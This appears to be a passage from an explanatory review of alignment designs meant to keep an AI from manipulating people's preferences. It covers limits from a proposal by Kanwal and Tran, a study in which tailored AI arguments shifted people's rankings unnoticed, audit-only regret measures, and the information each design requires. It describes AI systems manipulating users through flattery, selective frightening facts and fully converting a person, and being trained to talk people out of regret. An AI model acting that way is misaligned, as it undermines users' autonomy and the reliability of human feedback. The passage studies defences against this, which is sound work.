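Three other limits in the proposal might help. The first requires that the AI not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. If the conspiracy posts are false, this should protect Bob, but it wouldn't stop flattery or a frightening selection of true facts about dehydration. The second requires the AI to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want, which works against lock-in. The third limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. That could backfire, because the AI could resolve a half-converted Bob's inner conflict by converting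 him fully.

Some evidence also suggests that people's verdicts on an AI can miss its influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave participants arguments about how to rank a set of options. When it tailored the arguments to a participant's context, people reconsidered their rankings more often and moved closer to the AI's. They reported feeling more influenced, but their other ratings of the AI stayed about the same. The study measured decisions rather than lasting values, but a regret rule based on people's ratings of the AI would probably have detected no problem.

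A developer could keep the judgments people make after the AI has influenced them out of training, and use them only to audit the finished system. Training would then no longer reward the AI for talking people out of regret, and high regret would still be a useful warning. This protection against manipulation would weaken if the developer ran many versions and kept the one with the least regret.

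Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and report no experiment. They leave open how to represent preferences, how to measure distance and where to set each limit. They also acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing course involves addiction or discrimination.

### What the developer has to know

The designs that treat learning with more discrimination generally need to know more about the person.

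| Design | Information it needs |
|---|---|
| Real-time, final and myopic reward | Ratings as people give them |
| Initial reward | A judgment from before use |
| Natural shifts | How the person would have changed without the AI |
| Constrained real-time reward | The same, plus how each policy would change the person |
| Privileged reward | Which self to trust, and how that self would judge |
| ParetoUD | Every self the AI could produce, and how each would judge |
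| Recorded meta-preferences | Which changes and methods the person accepts, and a way to recognize those methods in use |
| Constructive Alignment | Estimates of well-being, preferences and beliefs, plus a baseline and a value for each limit |

ParetoUD's requirement looks impossible to meet for one person, since nobody can ask a student for the judgments they would make if they had changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest using data from other people. A developer would group many people by their present state of mind, learn one reward function for each group, and use recorded histories to learn how people move between groups. This assumes that people in the same state judge and change in the same way, and that the developer can tell which state someone is in. It also can't cover a state that no one has been in yet, which a new form of persuasion might produce.

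Using recorded meta-preferences requires less of this forecasting, but it does require evidence about how a change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need the same kind of evidence when they train an AI on moral judgments that shift over time. A later answer may reflect a better-formed view, or it may come from someone who no longer weighs all the information in front of them, and the developer has to know which before deciding what to train on. In the tutoring case, the transcripts would provide some of that evidence. A developer could check whether the tutor praised wrong answers as often as right ones, without having to decide whether the student ought to enjoy statistics.
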